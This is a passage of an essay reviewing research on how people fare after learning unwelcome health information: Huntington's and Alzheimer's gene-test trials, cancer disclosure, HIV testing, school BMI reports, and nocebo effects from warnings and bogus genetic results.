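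Now suppose she could do nothing with the result. She would lose 15 points by taking the test with feelings at full strength, and 3.75 with feelings at a quarter of their strength, so she would be right to decline either way. Overestimating hopes and fears in equal proportion can't make declining a mistake unless the information has some other value. The impact bias is therefore a better reason to question a refusal when the information is useful. It would also be a better reason if people got over bad news more completely than they got used to good news.

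The tenure study may also be a poor guide to other kinds of news. A professor who is denied tenure can start to recover because the loss has already happened, but a person who learns that she will develop a disease has the worst still ahead of her, and each new symptom could revive her fear. People can also regain their happiness without repairing the relationships that the news damaged. Hertwig and Ellerbrock's Interviewee C suspected that her sister had informed on her, and feared that finding out would split the family. Two years after reading her file, she might be as happy as before but still not be speaking to her sister.

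She may have made another mistake by not considering that the file might clear her sister. None of the interviewees who had suspicions mentioned this possibility, so they may have been comparing ignorance only with bad news. Asking someone to imagine each possible result before she decides could correct that error without revealing anything.

Another reason to respect a refusal, even one that may rest on a bad forecast, is that the person can usually change her mind later but can't unlearn the news. One 80-year-old interviewee began to change hers after hearing about another person's experience. Waiting does little harm unless the information will stop being useful in the meantime, as it would if a treatment worked only when started early.

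People can also be wrong about whether they will want to know. Nancy Wexler, who wrote *The Tiresias Complex*, spent her career studying the genetics of Huntington's disease, which had killed her mother. She and her sister assumed they would take the test once it existed. Hertwig and colleagues recount that the whole family then began having nightmares, and that both sisters decided against the test. In 2020, after revealing that she had the disease, Wexler said of a positive result, "I don't think I could have lived with that knowledge."

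## How people fare after learning of a grave health risk

Researchers have followed people who learned whether they carry the mutation that causes Huntington's disease, which Nancy Wexler chose not to find out about herself. On average, they coped better than Wexler expected she would. But they were a select group, and some studies isolate the effect of the news much better than others.

### The Huntington's test

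Doctors first offered a predictive test for Huntington's in 1986, before anyone had found the gene. Laboratories traced stretches of DNA near the gene through a family and used them to revise a person's odds. According to Wexler, many programmes called the test uninformative unless the result was at least 96% certain either way. Some people thought it futile to suffer over an answer that might still be wrong. The later test reads the gene itself, which removes that objection, yet Hills reports that less than a quarter of at-risk people take it.

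Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues (1992), in *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease*, followed 135 people in the Canadian testing programme. Everyone received counselling before and after the test. The researchers measured distress, depression and well-being before the result and about a week, six months and a year after it.

| Result | People | How they fared |
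|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 58 | Less distressed than before the test at every follow-up |
| Higher risk | 37 | No significant change at any follow-up, with small declines in distress and depression over the year |
| No change in risk | 40 | Lower well-being than before the test at every follow-up |

After a year, the people who got bad news were less depressed and had higher well-being than the people who got no news. That would fit the second dread curve described earlier, in which living with even odds causes most of the dread that a bad result would.

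But everyone in the study had enrolled in a testing programme, so those whose test proved uninformative had prepared for an answer and didn't get one. That disappointment could have lowered their well-being. Lisa has never asked for a result, so she has no such disappointment. The higher-risk group also had only 37 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest rise in distress.

Good news didn't help everyone. In *Predictive testing for Huntington disease in Canada*, Huggins, Bloch and colleagues (1992) studied 105 people who had learned that their risk was lower and, to their surprise, found adverse effects in about 10% of them. A woman who had decided against having children because she thought she would die young, for example, might find such a result hard to take.

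### The gene or the news?

A carrier who becomes depressed after her test result may be reacting to it, but Huntington's disease can also cause low mood and irritability, often before it affects movement. One way to separate these causes is to study carriers who don't know their status. *Characterization of a Large Group of Individuals with Huntington Disease* allows this because the researchers knew the gene status of relatives who had never sought a test. The table gives average scores for behavioural problems on a scale from 0 to 176, where higher is worse.

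| | Had sought testing | Had not sought testing |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the gene | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Doesn't carry it | 7.8 | 6.5 |

Carriers scored 4.9 points worse than non-carriers among people who had sought testing, and 4.7 points worse among people who hadn't. Because these gaps are almost the same, most of the difference between carriers and non-carriers probably comes from the disease, or from noticing early signs of it. People who had sought testing scored worse than those who hadn't, by 1.5 points among carriers and 1.3 among non-carriers, but differences that small could easily be due to chance.

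These groups were far from random samples. About half of all people at risk for Huntington's carry the gene, but 248 of the 289 tested relatives in this study (86%) did. Apparently, people who learn they don't carry it see little reason to join Huntington's research.

Suicide is harder to study. Almqvist, Bloch and colleagues (1999) recall in *A worldwide assessment of the frequency of suicide, suicide attempts* that before testing began, many people feared it would lead to suicides, especially among those with bad results. Counting the suicides that follow a test isn't enough to show whether the test caused them, because Huntington's raises the risk anyway. Alothman, Marshall and colleagues (2022) used English health records from 2001 to 2019 in *Risk of mortality from suicide in patients with Huntington’s disease is increased*, and found that patients had 9.2 times the odds of dying by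 suicide compared with other people (margin of error 4.9 to 17.4).

According to the review *Risk Factors and Interventions for Suicide in Huntington's Disease*, depressed mood predicts suicide attempts and deaths even before doctors can diagnose the disease. A carrier who kills herself two years after a bad test result might have done so anyway. To find out how many deaths the news causes, researchers would have to compare very large groups of similar carriers who do and don't know their results. Van Duijn, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Incidence of completed suicide and suicide attempts in a global prospective study*, used data from 20,912 participants just to estimate how often suicide occurs.

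### A trial that withheld the result

The first REVEAL trial gives a cleaner comparison because it assigned people at random to be told or not. In *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease*, Green, Roberts and colleagues (2009) tested 162 healthy adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's. They gave 111 of them their APOE result and withheld it from the other 51. "Carriers" here means people with at least one copy of the variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's.

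For a year, the researchers tracked anxiety (scored from 0 to 63), depression (0 to 60) and distress about the test itself (0 to 75). They treated 5 points as the smallest difference that would matter to a patient.

| Average over the year | Not told | Told | Carriers who were told, compared with the untold | Non-carriers who were told, compared with the untold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 4.4 | 4.5 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
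| Depression | 8.7 | 8.8 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Distress about the test | 7.5 | 6.9 | +1.4 | −2.5 |

None of these differences from the untold group was statistically significant. For anxiety and depression, the trial also ruled out effects large enough to matter. At worst, carriers' average anxiety was 1.7 points higher than the untold group's, and their depression 2.2 points higher. The finding on distress about the test was less certain. Six weeks after the result, carriers scored 2.7 points higher than the untold group, but the margin of error extended up to 6.5 points.

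In the bottom row, opposite effects on carriers and non-carriers mostly cancel out. With 53 carriers and 58 non-carriers, the average effect on distress was about (53 × 1.4 − 58 × 2.5) / 111, or −0.6. Anyone who looked only at that average would miss that carriers ended up more distressed than non-carriers, by a statistically significant 3.7 points.

Carriers were also more likely than non-carriers to say that learning about their risk had affected them badly overall, but no less likely to say they would take the test again. So a hedonist might count the result as a small loss for them, while a desire theorist might count it as a gain.

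The people who weren't told their results had volunteered for a gene test, and some were annoyed at not getting an answer. Sixteen per cent of them dropped out, compared with 5% of those who were told. After six months, they were slightly more distressed about the test than the carriers who had received bad news (8.9 against 8.6). The trial therefore compares people who got an answer with people who were refused one. A control group of people who had never wondered about their genes might have been less distressed.

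### Less counselling and more news

Everyone in that trial had attended a 90-minute group session and met a genetic counsellor before learning their result, which might be why they coped. *A randomized noninferiority trial of condensed protocols for genetic risk disclosure* (Green, Christensen and colleagues, 2015) tested shorter procedures on 343 relatives of people with Alzheimer's. One group received the full counselling. The other two got a brochure in the post instead of the teaching session, then heard their result from a counsellor in one group and a doctor in the other. Of the 343 people, 276 learned their result.

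A noninferiority trial tests whether a new procedure is worse than the old one by more than a limit set in advance, here 5 points. The shorter procedure passes if even the worst end of the margin of error is below that limit. After a year, people who had the brochure and a counsellor were at worst 2.0 points more anxious and 1.2 points more depressed than people who had the full counselling, so the shorter procedure passed comfortably.

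The version with a doctor also passed on anxiety and depression, but it failed on distress about the test at both six weeks and six months. At six weeks, its patients averaged 8.2 points for distress, compared with 2.8 for full counselling. Only four doctors took part, and they spent less time with each person, so the result may not hold for doctors in general.

Carriers in this trial were more distressed about the test than non-carriers. The difference shrank from 4.9 points at six weeks to 3.0 at six months, but was still 2.4 points at a year.

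About a quarter of the participants (26%) had at least moderate anxiety, depression or distress at one or more follow-ups. There was no comparison group of people who weren't told their risk, so we can't tell how many would have felt that way anyway.

Another REVEAL trial is closer to a test of volunteered information. Christensen, Roberts and colleagues (2016), in *Disclosing Pleiotropic Effects During Genetic Risk Assessment for Alzheimer Disease*, studied 257 people who wanted to learn about their risk of Alzheimer's. The APOE variant that raises this risk is also linked, more weakly, to heart disease. The researchers told 138 people only about Alzheimer's. They told the other 119 about the link to heart disease as well, and listed ways to protect the heart, such as exercising and quitting smoking.

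The researchers had set a margin of 5 points in either direction. After a year, both groups averaged 3.5 for anxiety, give or take 1.0. The group told about heart risk averaged 7.1 for depression and the other group 6.4, a difference of 0.7 (confidence interval −1.0 to 2.4). Both results fell well inside the 5-point margin.

Carriers who heard about both diseases got more bad news than those who heard only about Alzheimer's, yet they were less distressed about the test, scoring 2.3 against 7.1. Christensen and colleagues speculate that being able to do something about one disease eased their worry about the other. This result is too weak to rely on, since only 32 carriers heard about both diseases and the comparison wasn't one of the trial's main outcomes.

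The researchers told people in the group receiving the extra news beforehand that they would hear about heart disease, and 15% of that group dropped out before getting any results, compared with 8% of the other group. The trial also did not test the harder case, in which someone asks about her heart and learns that she is more likely to get dementia.

### People who already have memory problems

Unlike a healthy 52-year-old, people with mild cognitive impairment can't think of Alzheimer's as decades away. They have memory problems that don't yet disrupt daily life much, and roughly 10% to 15% of them develop Alzheimer's dementia each year.

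In *Disclosing genetic risk for Alzheimer's dementia to individuals with mild cognitive impairment*, Christensen, Karlawish and colleagues (2020) gave 114 people with mild cognitive impairment, aged 74 on average, an estimate of their chance of developing dementia within three years. Of these, 75 also learned their APOE genetic test result, which was used in their estimate. The other 39 got an estimate that didn't use APOE.

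The margins were 3.3 points on an anxiety scale running from 20 to 80 and 1.0 point on a depression scale running from 0 to 15. At worst, the people who learned their gene result scored 2.3 points higher on anxiety and 0.5 points higher on depression than the others, so both differences were within the margins.

The researchers also knew the genes of the people they hadn't told, so we can compare carriers who learned their result with carriers who didn't. This table shows average distress about the test on a scale from 0 to 60.

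| | Told their gene result | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 13.5 | 9.7 |
| Non-carriers | 6.7 | 14.1 |

Telling non-carriers their carrier status lowered their distress by 7.4 points. Telling carriers seems to have raised theirs by 3.8 points, but only 17 carriers were not told, so a difference of that size could be due to chance.

Good news may have helped so much because people with failing memories expect bad news. Before the results, the people who were going to be told put their chance of developing dementia within three years at 35% on average. Afterwards, carriers put it at 44% and non-carriers at 25%, so the average was still about 35%. The results changed individuals' beliefs without making the group more pessimistic overall, as in the earlier model of a patient whose beliefs follow the evidence.

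The trial didn't establish that carriers fared as well as non-carriers once both knew their results. Carriers might have been as much as 4.1 points more anxious, which is beyond the margin. Everyone had to bring a companion, so the results may not hold for people who would hear the news alone. The people who weren't told could get their gene result once the study ended, so they spent six months waiting. Christensen and colleagues suggest that the wait may have made them anxious. In this group, 29% crossed a threshold for extra monitoring, compared with 14% of the people who were told.

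### Brain scans, blood tests and people with two copies

An APOE test estimates a person's lifetime risk of Alzheimer's, whereas brain scans and some blood tests can detect signs that amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease, is already present. During the first REVEAL trial, from 2000 to 2003, counsellors explained that the gene test had no medical benefit. But doctors can now prescribe drugs that modestly slow the disease in some people with early symptoms, and they test for amyloid first. A scan could therefore upset someone and still leave them better off.

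The gene trials are only a rough guide to how people will react to such news. The participants with mild cognitive impairment were more distressed about the test than the healthy people in earlier trials, possibly because their estimates covered the next three years rather than the rest of their lives. A positive scan might make the disease feel similarly near. How certain the bad news is may matter less. A 2022 review, *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer’s Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals*, reports similarly low distress among people who learn of a gene that only raises their risk and people who learn of a mutation that makes a disease certain. The review also describes worse performance on memory tests among people who know their APOE result, which mood questionnaires wouldn't detect.

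The worst APOE result is two copies of the risky variant. Only three people in the first REVEAL trial's disclosure group had it, and two of them later had anxiety or depression scores high enough to trigger a safety interview. Both attributed this to other events in their lives. Three people are too few to generalise from, so the trial provides little evidence about how people with the worst result fare.

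*CONNECT4 APOE*, the 2026 trial of telephone and video, included 130 people with two copies, but it also had no comparison group of people who weren't told their results. It does offer some reassurance that the volunteers were typical, since the 34 people who declined to take part were not noticeably more anxious or depressed than the 616 who agreed.

### Why cancer doesn't settle the question

Three kinds of evidence bear on how people fare after learning they have cancer, but in all of them the effects of knowing are hard to separate from the effects of being ill. Cancer should otherwise be the best place to study the effects of bad news, because doctors tell far more people that they have cancer than that they carry a risky gene.

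Suicide becomes more common just after a cancer diagnosis. The timing suggests that the news is one cause, since a tumour seldom changes much in a week. But illness and treatment may also contribute, because people are often diagnosed after they begin to feel ill, and within days they may be in pain, in hospital or waiting for surgery. The rise is a good reason to look after newly diagnosed patients, but it doesn't show whether they would have been better off not knowing, because a patient who doesn't know about a treatable cancer is unlikely to be treated for it.

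In some countries families often ask doctors to keep the diagnosis from the patient, which lets researchers compare patients who know with patients who don't. But families don't make this choice at random. If they mostly protect relatives who are frail or easily frightened, the patients who know will seem to be doing better even if knowing does nothing for them. Patients who weren't told may also have guessed. A mother who is having chemotherapy, and whose daughter stops talking when she comes into the room, can infer the bad news, just as the patient of Caplin and Leahy's kindly doctor can infer it from his silence. If researchers count her as not knowing, they are measuring how people fare when they suspect the truth and have nobody to discuss it with.

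Research on prognosis has a similar difficulty. A patient who gets weaker every week may realise that she is dying, and the weakness may depress her whether or not anyone has told her what it means. Adjusting statistically for cancer stage helps, but two patients at the same stage can feel very different.

Researchers can partly get around this by randomly assigning doctors to training in frank conversation. Suppose the training raises the share of patients who learn their prognosis from 40% to 60%, and that learning it lowers a patient's mood by 5 points. The two groups of patients would then differ by only 1 point on average (0.2 × 5), which is too small for most trials to detect. Training might also make doctors kinder or better listeners, which could help patients whether or not they learned their prognosis.

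A randomized trial of telling patients they have cancer would require doctors to hide the diagnosis from half of them, which would be indefensible. The REVEAL researchers could withhold a gene result because the participants had agreed to it and no treatment depended on knowing. The more useful medical information is, the harder it is to justify keeping it from a control group. The best-controlled evidence therefore concerns information that people could do little with, and it leaves out much of the good that knowing can do.

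### The few people an average can hide

Even a well-run trial can miss serious harm to a few people. If depression scores had risen by 30 points for three of the 111 people who got their result in the first REVEAL trial, and hadn't changed for the rest, the group's average would have risen by only 0.8. That is within the trial's margin of error for depression, which ran from −1.7 to 1.8.

Green and colleagues looked for people harmed by their result by holding safety interviews with 13 participants whose scores were high or had risen sharply. These were three of those not told their result (6%), four non-carriers (7%) and six carriers (11%). None blamed the result; they mentioned things like illness in the family and stress at work. Some may have been wrong about the cause, but even if none was, finding no cases of harm among 53 carriers is compatible with a true rate of about one in 20.

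People give a different impression when researchers ask them directly how they feel. In a study by Romero and colleagues, summarised in *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer’s disease biomarkers*, 8 of 27 carriers said they felt depressed a month after learning their APOE result. Five said so at four months and four at ten months, while no non-carrier ever did. The carriers may only have meant that they felt sad, but their answers suggest that the result affected some of them in a way that group averages on a clinical scale don't show. The same review describes interviews with 17 carriers from the first REVEAL trial, four of whom were relieved because they had expected their risk to be even higher.

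The people in most danger were often not in the trials. In the trial of shorter counselling, Green and colleagues removed six people with high depression scores, and one who had suggested that the result might influence a future decision about suicide. Another seven withdrew partly because they were worried about how they would react. In the first trial, 301 people had a telephone interview, but only 162 were randomly assigned. It was reasonable to turn away a volunteer at risk of suicide, but an AI system or website may give the same result to such a person without screening them.

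If one carrier in a thousand reacted disastrously to an APOE result, all the REVEAL trials together would probably not have included a single case, but a company that gave the result to a million carriers would cause about a thousand such reactions.

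## What people do with unwelcome information, and how expectation acts on the body

The REVEAL trials mostly tested news that people could do little about. A smoker who learns that her genes raise her risk of lung cancer, by contrast, can stop smoking. The news could save her life even if it frightens her, but only if she acts on it.

### Genetic risks and everyday habits

*The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 18 trials of news that people could act on. Each trial gave some people a DNA-based estimate of their risk of a disease that healthier behaviour can help prevent, such as lung cancer or type 2 diabetes, and gave the rest another kind of estimate or none. Some scientists had hoped that news about people's own DNA would motivate them more than ordinary health advice, while others had feared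 that it would make them fatalistic.

Six of the trials, with 2,663 people, measured whether smokers quit. If 10% of smokers would quit without learning their genetic risk, the pooled result implies that about 9% would quit after learning it, with a margin of error from about 7% to 13%. The table gives the pooled results for other behaviours in standard deviations, where a positive number means healthier behaviour among people who got the genetic estimate.

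| Behaviour | Trials | People | Effect | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | 7 | 1,784 | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.24 |
| Exercise | 6 | 1,704 | −0.03 | −0.14 to 0.07 |
| Attending screening or a support programme | 2 | 891 | −0.04 | −0.20 to 0.11 |
| Drinking less alcohol | 3 | 239 | 0.07 | −0.20 to 0.35 |

These results support neither the hope nor the fear. Even the effect on diet, if real, would be small: a randomly chosen person who got the estimate would eat better than one who didn't about 53 times in 100. In five of six comparisons, people who learned that they carried a risky variant didn't clearly behave differently from people who learned that they didn't carry one. In the sixth, from a REVEAL trial, carriers were more likely to report a change in the medicines or vitamins they took. That difference could be due to chance, since at least one of six independent comparisons would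 look significant about a quarter of the time even if carriers and non-carriers behaved the same.

The evidence has serious weaknesses. Of the 18 trials, Hollands and colleagues judged only four to be at low risk of bias, and in ten the groups differed in more than the genetic news they received. Most of the trials relied on people's own reports of their habits. One of the four better trials, *Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk*, used monitors to measure how active 569 English adults were. Eight weeks after learning their genetic risk of diabetes, people were no more active than those who had received only standard advice. The margin of error excluded the smallest difference the trial was designed to detect.

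One likely reason is that most of these results changed people's estimated risk only a little. If a 15% chance of lung cancer hasn't persuaded someone to quit smoking, an 18% chance probably won't.

Another is that changing a habit takes effort every day, whereas a patient can book a scan once. Hollands and colleagues cite non-randomised studies of families with a history of breast, ovarian or bowel cancer, in which people who learned that they carried a risky mutation had more screening and preventive surgery. These people had often sought the test, so some may already have planned to act on a bad result. A large, well-run trial that offered a genetic assessment to people who had put off bowel cancer screening found no increase in screening. But those people were at average risk, so a typical result would have given them less reason to hurry.

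More specific advice might help. In one of the 18 trials, people learned how their genes affected their response to salt, caffeine and vitamin C, and got recommendations about how much to consume. "Eat less salt" is easier to act on than "you have a raised risk of heart disease", but Hollands and colleagues found too few trials of this kind to say whether specific advice works better.

### HIV results and a cheap way to act on them

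An HIV result can change a person's beliefs much more than most of these gene tests. *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status* (Thornton, 2008) describes an experiment in rural Malawi. Nurses offered 3,185 people an HIV test at home, and 91% accepted. Two to four months later, people could collect their results from tents that the researchers had placed at random, about two kilometres away on average. Each person had also drawn a token from a bag to determine whether they would get a voucher worth up to three dollars for collecting their result.

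Only 34% of people without a voucher collected their results. Even the smallest voucher, worth about a tenth of a day's wage, doubled that share, so most of those who would have stayed away without one can't have been very determined to avoid them.

The vouchers also helped with self-selection. People who choose to learn their HIV status may already be more careful about sex, but the token a person draws from a bag is unrelated to how careful they are. Suppose vouchers raise the share of people who learn their result by 40 percentage points and raise condom purchases by 0.4 per person. If vouchers affect purchases only by getting people to collect their results, the people who learned because of a voucher must have bought an average of one more condom each (0.4 / 0.4).

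Two months after the results became available, interviewers visited people in two of the three districts and offered them subsidised condoms. Thornton used the vouchers and the distance to the tents to estimate that sexually active people who learned they had HIV bought about two more condoms than infected people who hadn't learned their result. She found no effect among people who learned they didn't have HIV. Learning the result also had no clear effect on whether people had sex.

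The estimate for infected people depends on only 52 of them. The "two" is rounded from 1.69, the difference between the news's effect on purchases by infected people and its effect on purchases by uninfected people. The news seemed to lower purchases among the uninfected by 0.30, so the rise among the infected was about 1.4 condoms, just short of statistical significance. Buying a condom also doesn't prove that anyone used it. The method shows how the news affected people who could be persuaded to collect it by a small payment or a short walk. People who would refuse regardless might respond differently.

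It makes sense that bad news would have more effect here than good news. About 6% of the people tested had HIV. Someone who thought her risk was average would lower her estimate from 6% to nearly zero after a negative result, but raise it to nearly 100% after a positive one. People who tested positive also had a new reason to use condoms, which an interviewer was selling cheaply at their door.

But the condoms would mainly have protected her partner. At the time, only about a third of the participants expected treatment to be available within five years, so an infected person had much less to gain from knowing than she would today. Learning the truth can lead someone to do something useful without making that person better off.

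### Telling parents about their child's weight

Some schools measure pupils' body mass index (BMI), which is weight adjusted for height, and report it to parents, on the theory that parents who learn that their child is overweight will do something about it. Madsen, Thompson and Linchey (2021), in *Effect of School-Based Body Mass Index Reporting in California Public Schools*, tested this by randomly assigning schools to three groups. The first group weighed pupils and sent reports home, the second weighed them without sending reports, and the third did neither.

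The reports had no detectable effect on the weight of the heavier children. Among 6,534 pupils whose BMI was in the top 15% nationally for their age and sex, the difference after two years was 0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.03, according to Physician's Weekly. This rules out all but a tiny benefit, so it is much stronger evidence of failure than a small trial could give.

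Pupils also became slightly less satisfied with their weight. The review *The unintended consequences of school-based health and nutrition policies* puts the fall at 3.2% after two years. But this result comes from comparing all the pupils whom schools weighed with those they didn't, so the weighing itself may have caused the fall, whether or not a letter went home. The review also reports that pupils who thought of themselves as very overweight felt more pressure from their families to diet if their school had weighed them. However, worrying methods of weight control became 5.2% less common after a year.

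A badly written letter probably wasn't the problem. Thompson, Linchey and Madsen (2015), in *Critical Elements of a School Report to Parents on Body Mass Index*, had asked 79 Californian parents what the letter should look like. They wanted pictures, a clear explanation of BMI, no stigmatising language and suggestions the whole family could follow.

Ignorance was part of the problem, but correcting it may not have been enough. In Arkansas, which began sending parents reports on their children's weight after a 2003 law, parents often failed to recognise that their child was overweight. Their judgements became more accurate after the law took effect, according to *Public Policy Versus Individual Rights in Childhood Obesity Interventions*. But a parent who knows that her son is overweight still has to change what he eats every day, perhaps on a tight budget. Many parents in studies reviewed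 in *Communication of children's weight status* wanted practical, individual help after receiving a report, and were frustrated when none came.

### Correcting a belief that is badly wrong

Information should change behaviour most when people are badly mistaken and can easily act on the truth. Older people in rural Malawi, for example, greatly underestimated their chances of survival. In surveys from 2006 to 2018, those aged 45 and over put their chance of living another five years at between 46% and 58% on average, when life tables suggested 83% to 87%. Many had lived through the worst of the AIDS epidemic and hadn't noticed how much treatment had since lengthened people's lives.

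In *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours*, Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this pessimism. They showed people in randomly chosen villages three videos explaining that Malawians now live longer, and pictures of the survival chances for their age and sex. A year later, about 6.4% of people in those villages had multiple partners without using condoms, compared with 7.6% elsewhere. The share who had abstained from sex for the past year was 36.1%, compared with 33.3% elsewhere. People might have lied about their sexual behaviour, but pregnancies and births also fell in the villages that saw the videos.

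The researchers had thought that people who expected to live longer might take better care of themselves. That doesn't seem to have happened, because people became more optimistic about others' survival but not about their own. They also came to think that having several partners was riskier. Ciancio and colleagues attribute this to people realising that those with HIV were living longer too, so more of their potential partners would be infected. The videos gave good news about the population and never mentioned this unwelcome implication.

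The people who had been most mistaken didn't change their beliefs more than the others. Ciancio and colleagues suspect that the story in the videos mattered more than the statistics. So even when people are badly mistaken, a correction may not change their beliefs much, especially if they think they know better about their own case.

Having an easy alternative may matter at least as much. Ciancio and colleagues cite a trial in which teenagers learned how the risk of HIV varied with a partner's age, after which unprotected sex and pregnancies fell. A girl who learns that older men are more likely to be infected can choose a younger boyfriend, which is much easier than giving up sex.

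None of these experiments varied both how wrong people were and how easily they could act, so how much each matters is partly guesswork. A better test would randomly decide both who hears a piece of bad news, such as a raised risk of diabetes, and who gets practical help, such as free cooking classes. If the news helped people only when they also got the classes, researchers would know that a lack of practical help had been holding them back.

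### How expecting a symptom can bring it on

News can also affect the body without changing anyone's decisions. Suppose a patient starts a new drug and reads that it can cause headaches. She may notice a slight ache she would otherwise have ignored, or blame the drug for a headache she would have had anyway. The warning can also give her a headache, since worry tenses muscles and people who expect pain tend to feel it more strongly. Only the last of these is a nocebo effect in the strict sense, but patients will report all three on a questionnaire about side effects.

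Drug trials provide a lot of evidence that expectation affects the body, because people who take dummy pills also report side effects, often the ones their doctors warned them about. But some of them would have felt ill without any pill. Suppose 10 in 100 people get headaches in an ordinary week, 16 in 100 get them on a dummy pill and 20 in 100 get them on the real drug. Of those 20, 10 would have had headaches anyway, 6 get them from taking a pill they think might cause headaches, and only 4 get them from the drug's chemistry.

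The SAMSON trial in Britain enrolled people who had stopped taking cholesterol-lowering statins because of side effects. They took a statin in some months, a dummy pill in others and nothing in the rest, without knowing which pill was which. Their symptoms were nearly as bad on the dummy pill as on the statin, and much milder in the months without a pill.

To isolate the effect of a warning, researchers have to give everyone the same drug and warn only some of them. An Italian trial did this with finasteride, a drug for enlarged prostates that can cause sexual problems. The men whose doctors warned them about these problems reported them far more often than the men who weren't warned. Some of the difference may have arisen because the warning made men more willing to admit to problems they already had, but worrying about impotence can easily cause it.

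### False results from a gene test

If a warning about a pill can cause symptoms, a warning about a gene might too. StatsChat's *Placebo genes?* (2019) calls this "not a ridiculous idea", since there is no obvious reason expectations should matter for pills and injections but not for genes. *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk* (Turnwald et al., 2018) tested the idea by giving people randomly assigned gene results.

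Researchers first tested each participant's genes. They then randomly told each person, regardless of the real result, that they had either a high-risk or a protective version of a gene linked to obesity. In the first experiment, 116 people heard about a gene said to affect their capacity for exercise, and then ran. In the second, 107 people heard about a gene said to affect how full they feel, and then ate.

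People's bodies tended to respond as their gene results had led them to expect. The result affected their breathing and circulation during exercise, how hard the run felt and how long they kept going. In the second experiment, it affected how full people felt after eating and the physical signs of fullness. Some of these effects were larger than the effects of the gene itself.

The experiment by Turnwald and colleagues was too short to establish their conclusion that learning about a genetic risk can change the risk itself. Participants held a possibly false belief for only about an hour before the researchers told them the truth, according to Medical Xpress (2018). Someone who tires sooner on a treadmill today may or may not gain weight over the next ten years. Everyone received either good news or bad news, so comparing the two groups doesn't show how much of the difference came from bad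 news doing harm and how much from good news helping. With fewer than 60 people in each group, a simple comparison would probably miss any effect much smaller than half a standard deviation, and the effects that did show up may look larger than they are.

The closest later test found changes in feelings but not in the body. Vogel, Barthel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses*, took cheek swabs from 76 people, mostly psychology students, and gave them made-up results. One group heard that their genes made them highly sensitive to stress, and that their heart rate and stress hormones would rise more than other people's. A second group heard that they had low sensitivity. A third heard that they had low sensitivity to stress but also got bad news about diabetes. Everyone then gave a speech in a mock job interview and counted backwards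 from 2043 in steps of 17 in front of two expressionless judges.

The group given bad news about stress were more worried about their result, averaging 2.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.4 and 1.9 in the other groups. At each of two points in the experiment, they were also more restless than one of the other groups, but not both. The bad news had no detectable effect on their mood, their short-term memory, or how much their blood pressure, heart rate and stress hormone levels rose.

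The study isn't a direct replication, because stress differs from exercise and eating, and people already know a lot about how they handle it. The group given bad news rated their belief in their own sensitivity at only 3 out of 5 on average. A modest physical effect could also go undetected in a group of about 25. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that learning a gene result will always change the body to match.

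Vogel and colleagues also found that the bad news didn't make people remember the previous three months as more stressful. But they cite earlier research in which people who got genetic feedback about depression reported more past symptoms. The feedback couldn't have changed how those people felt before they got it, so it must have changed what they remembered or were willing to report.

### Memory after an Alzheimer's gene test

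Expectations might also affect how well people remember. Lineweaver, Bondi and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Knowledge of APOE Genotype on Subjective and Objective Memory Performance*, gave memory tests to healthy people aged 52 to 89, some of whom knew their APOE result. In one test, people heard two short stories and tried to repeat them immediately and again half an hour later. The table shows how many of the stories' 50 ideas they remembered on average.

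| | Knew their result | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers, at once | 22.9 | 31.9 |
| Carriers, after 30 minutes | 17.7 | 28.1 |
| Non-carriers, at once | 25.6 | 28.4 |
| Non-carriers, after 30 minutes | 20.6 | 24.3 |

After half an hour, carriers who knew their result remembered 10.4 fewer ideas than carriers who didn't, a very large difference of more than one standard deviation. They also rated their own memory lower. If they expected to do badly, they may have tried less hard or given up sooner. The testers didn't know who had which gene or who knew their result, so the testers' expectations couldn't have influenced the scores.

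But Lineweaver and colleagues didn't randomly decide who learned their result. The people who knew had accepted an offer to find out, perhaps because some were already worried about their memory. Most of the others had never had the offer, and 15 had turned it down. Non-carriers who knew their result remembered 3.7 fewer ideas after half an hour than non-carriers who didn't. That difference could be due to chance, but good news shouldn't make anyone's memory worse, so it might mean that the people who chose to know had slightly worse memories to begin with. If we subtract it from the carriers' difference of 10.4 ideas, bad news would account for 6.7.

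Other results are hard to reconcile with a general loss of memory. Carriers who knew their result did no worse than carriers who didn't at redrawing a complicated figure from memory. Among people who didn't know their result, carriers rated their own memory higher on some scales than non-carriers did, which Lineweaver and colleagues thought might mean the sample was unusual. Only 23 carriers in each group took the story test, partly because the researchers mistakenly left 30 people out.

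A later study found that knowing one's APOE result made no significant difference to performance overall, though it used a different test. In *Task Order Moderates the Effects of APOE Genotype Awareness*, Menon, Shoemaker and colleagues (2025) asked 196 older adults to repeat strings of digits forwards and backwards. They told everyone that the study was about how APOE affects thinking, which should have made any fear of failure worse.

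When Menon and colleagues then compared results by test order, carriers who knew their result scored lower at repeating digits backwards than carriers who didn't if they did the digit tests first (8.7 against 10.7), but higher if they did them last (10.4 against 7.6). The researchers suggest that the fear of confirming a bad expectation had worn off by the end. That might explain why the gap closed, but not why it reversed. This wasn't their planned main analysis, so chance is at least as good an explanation until someone repeats the result.

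If the effect on memory is real, it could do practical harm. A doctor might mistake a carrier's anxiety for early dementia, and the diagnosis would then seem to confirm the carrier's fears. One precaution is to test patients' memory before telling them their genetic test results, so that the news can't affect their scores. They would still get all the information they asked for.

### Softening a warning without hiding it

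Patients need to know about side effects to choose a treatment and to recognise a dangerous reaction, but telling them can cause nocebo effects. So researchers have looked for ways to give the same facts with less harm. The simplest is to say that 90 in 100 people don't get headaches from a drug, rather than that 10 in 100 do. Trials of this positive framing have had mixed results, so doctors can't count on it to prevent side effects.

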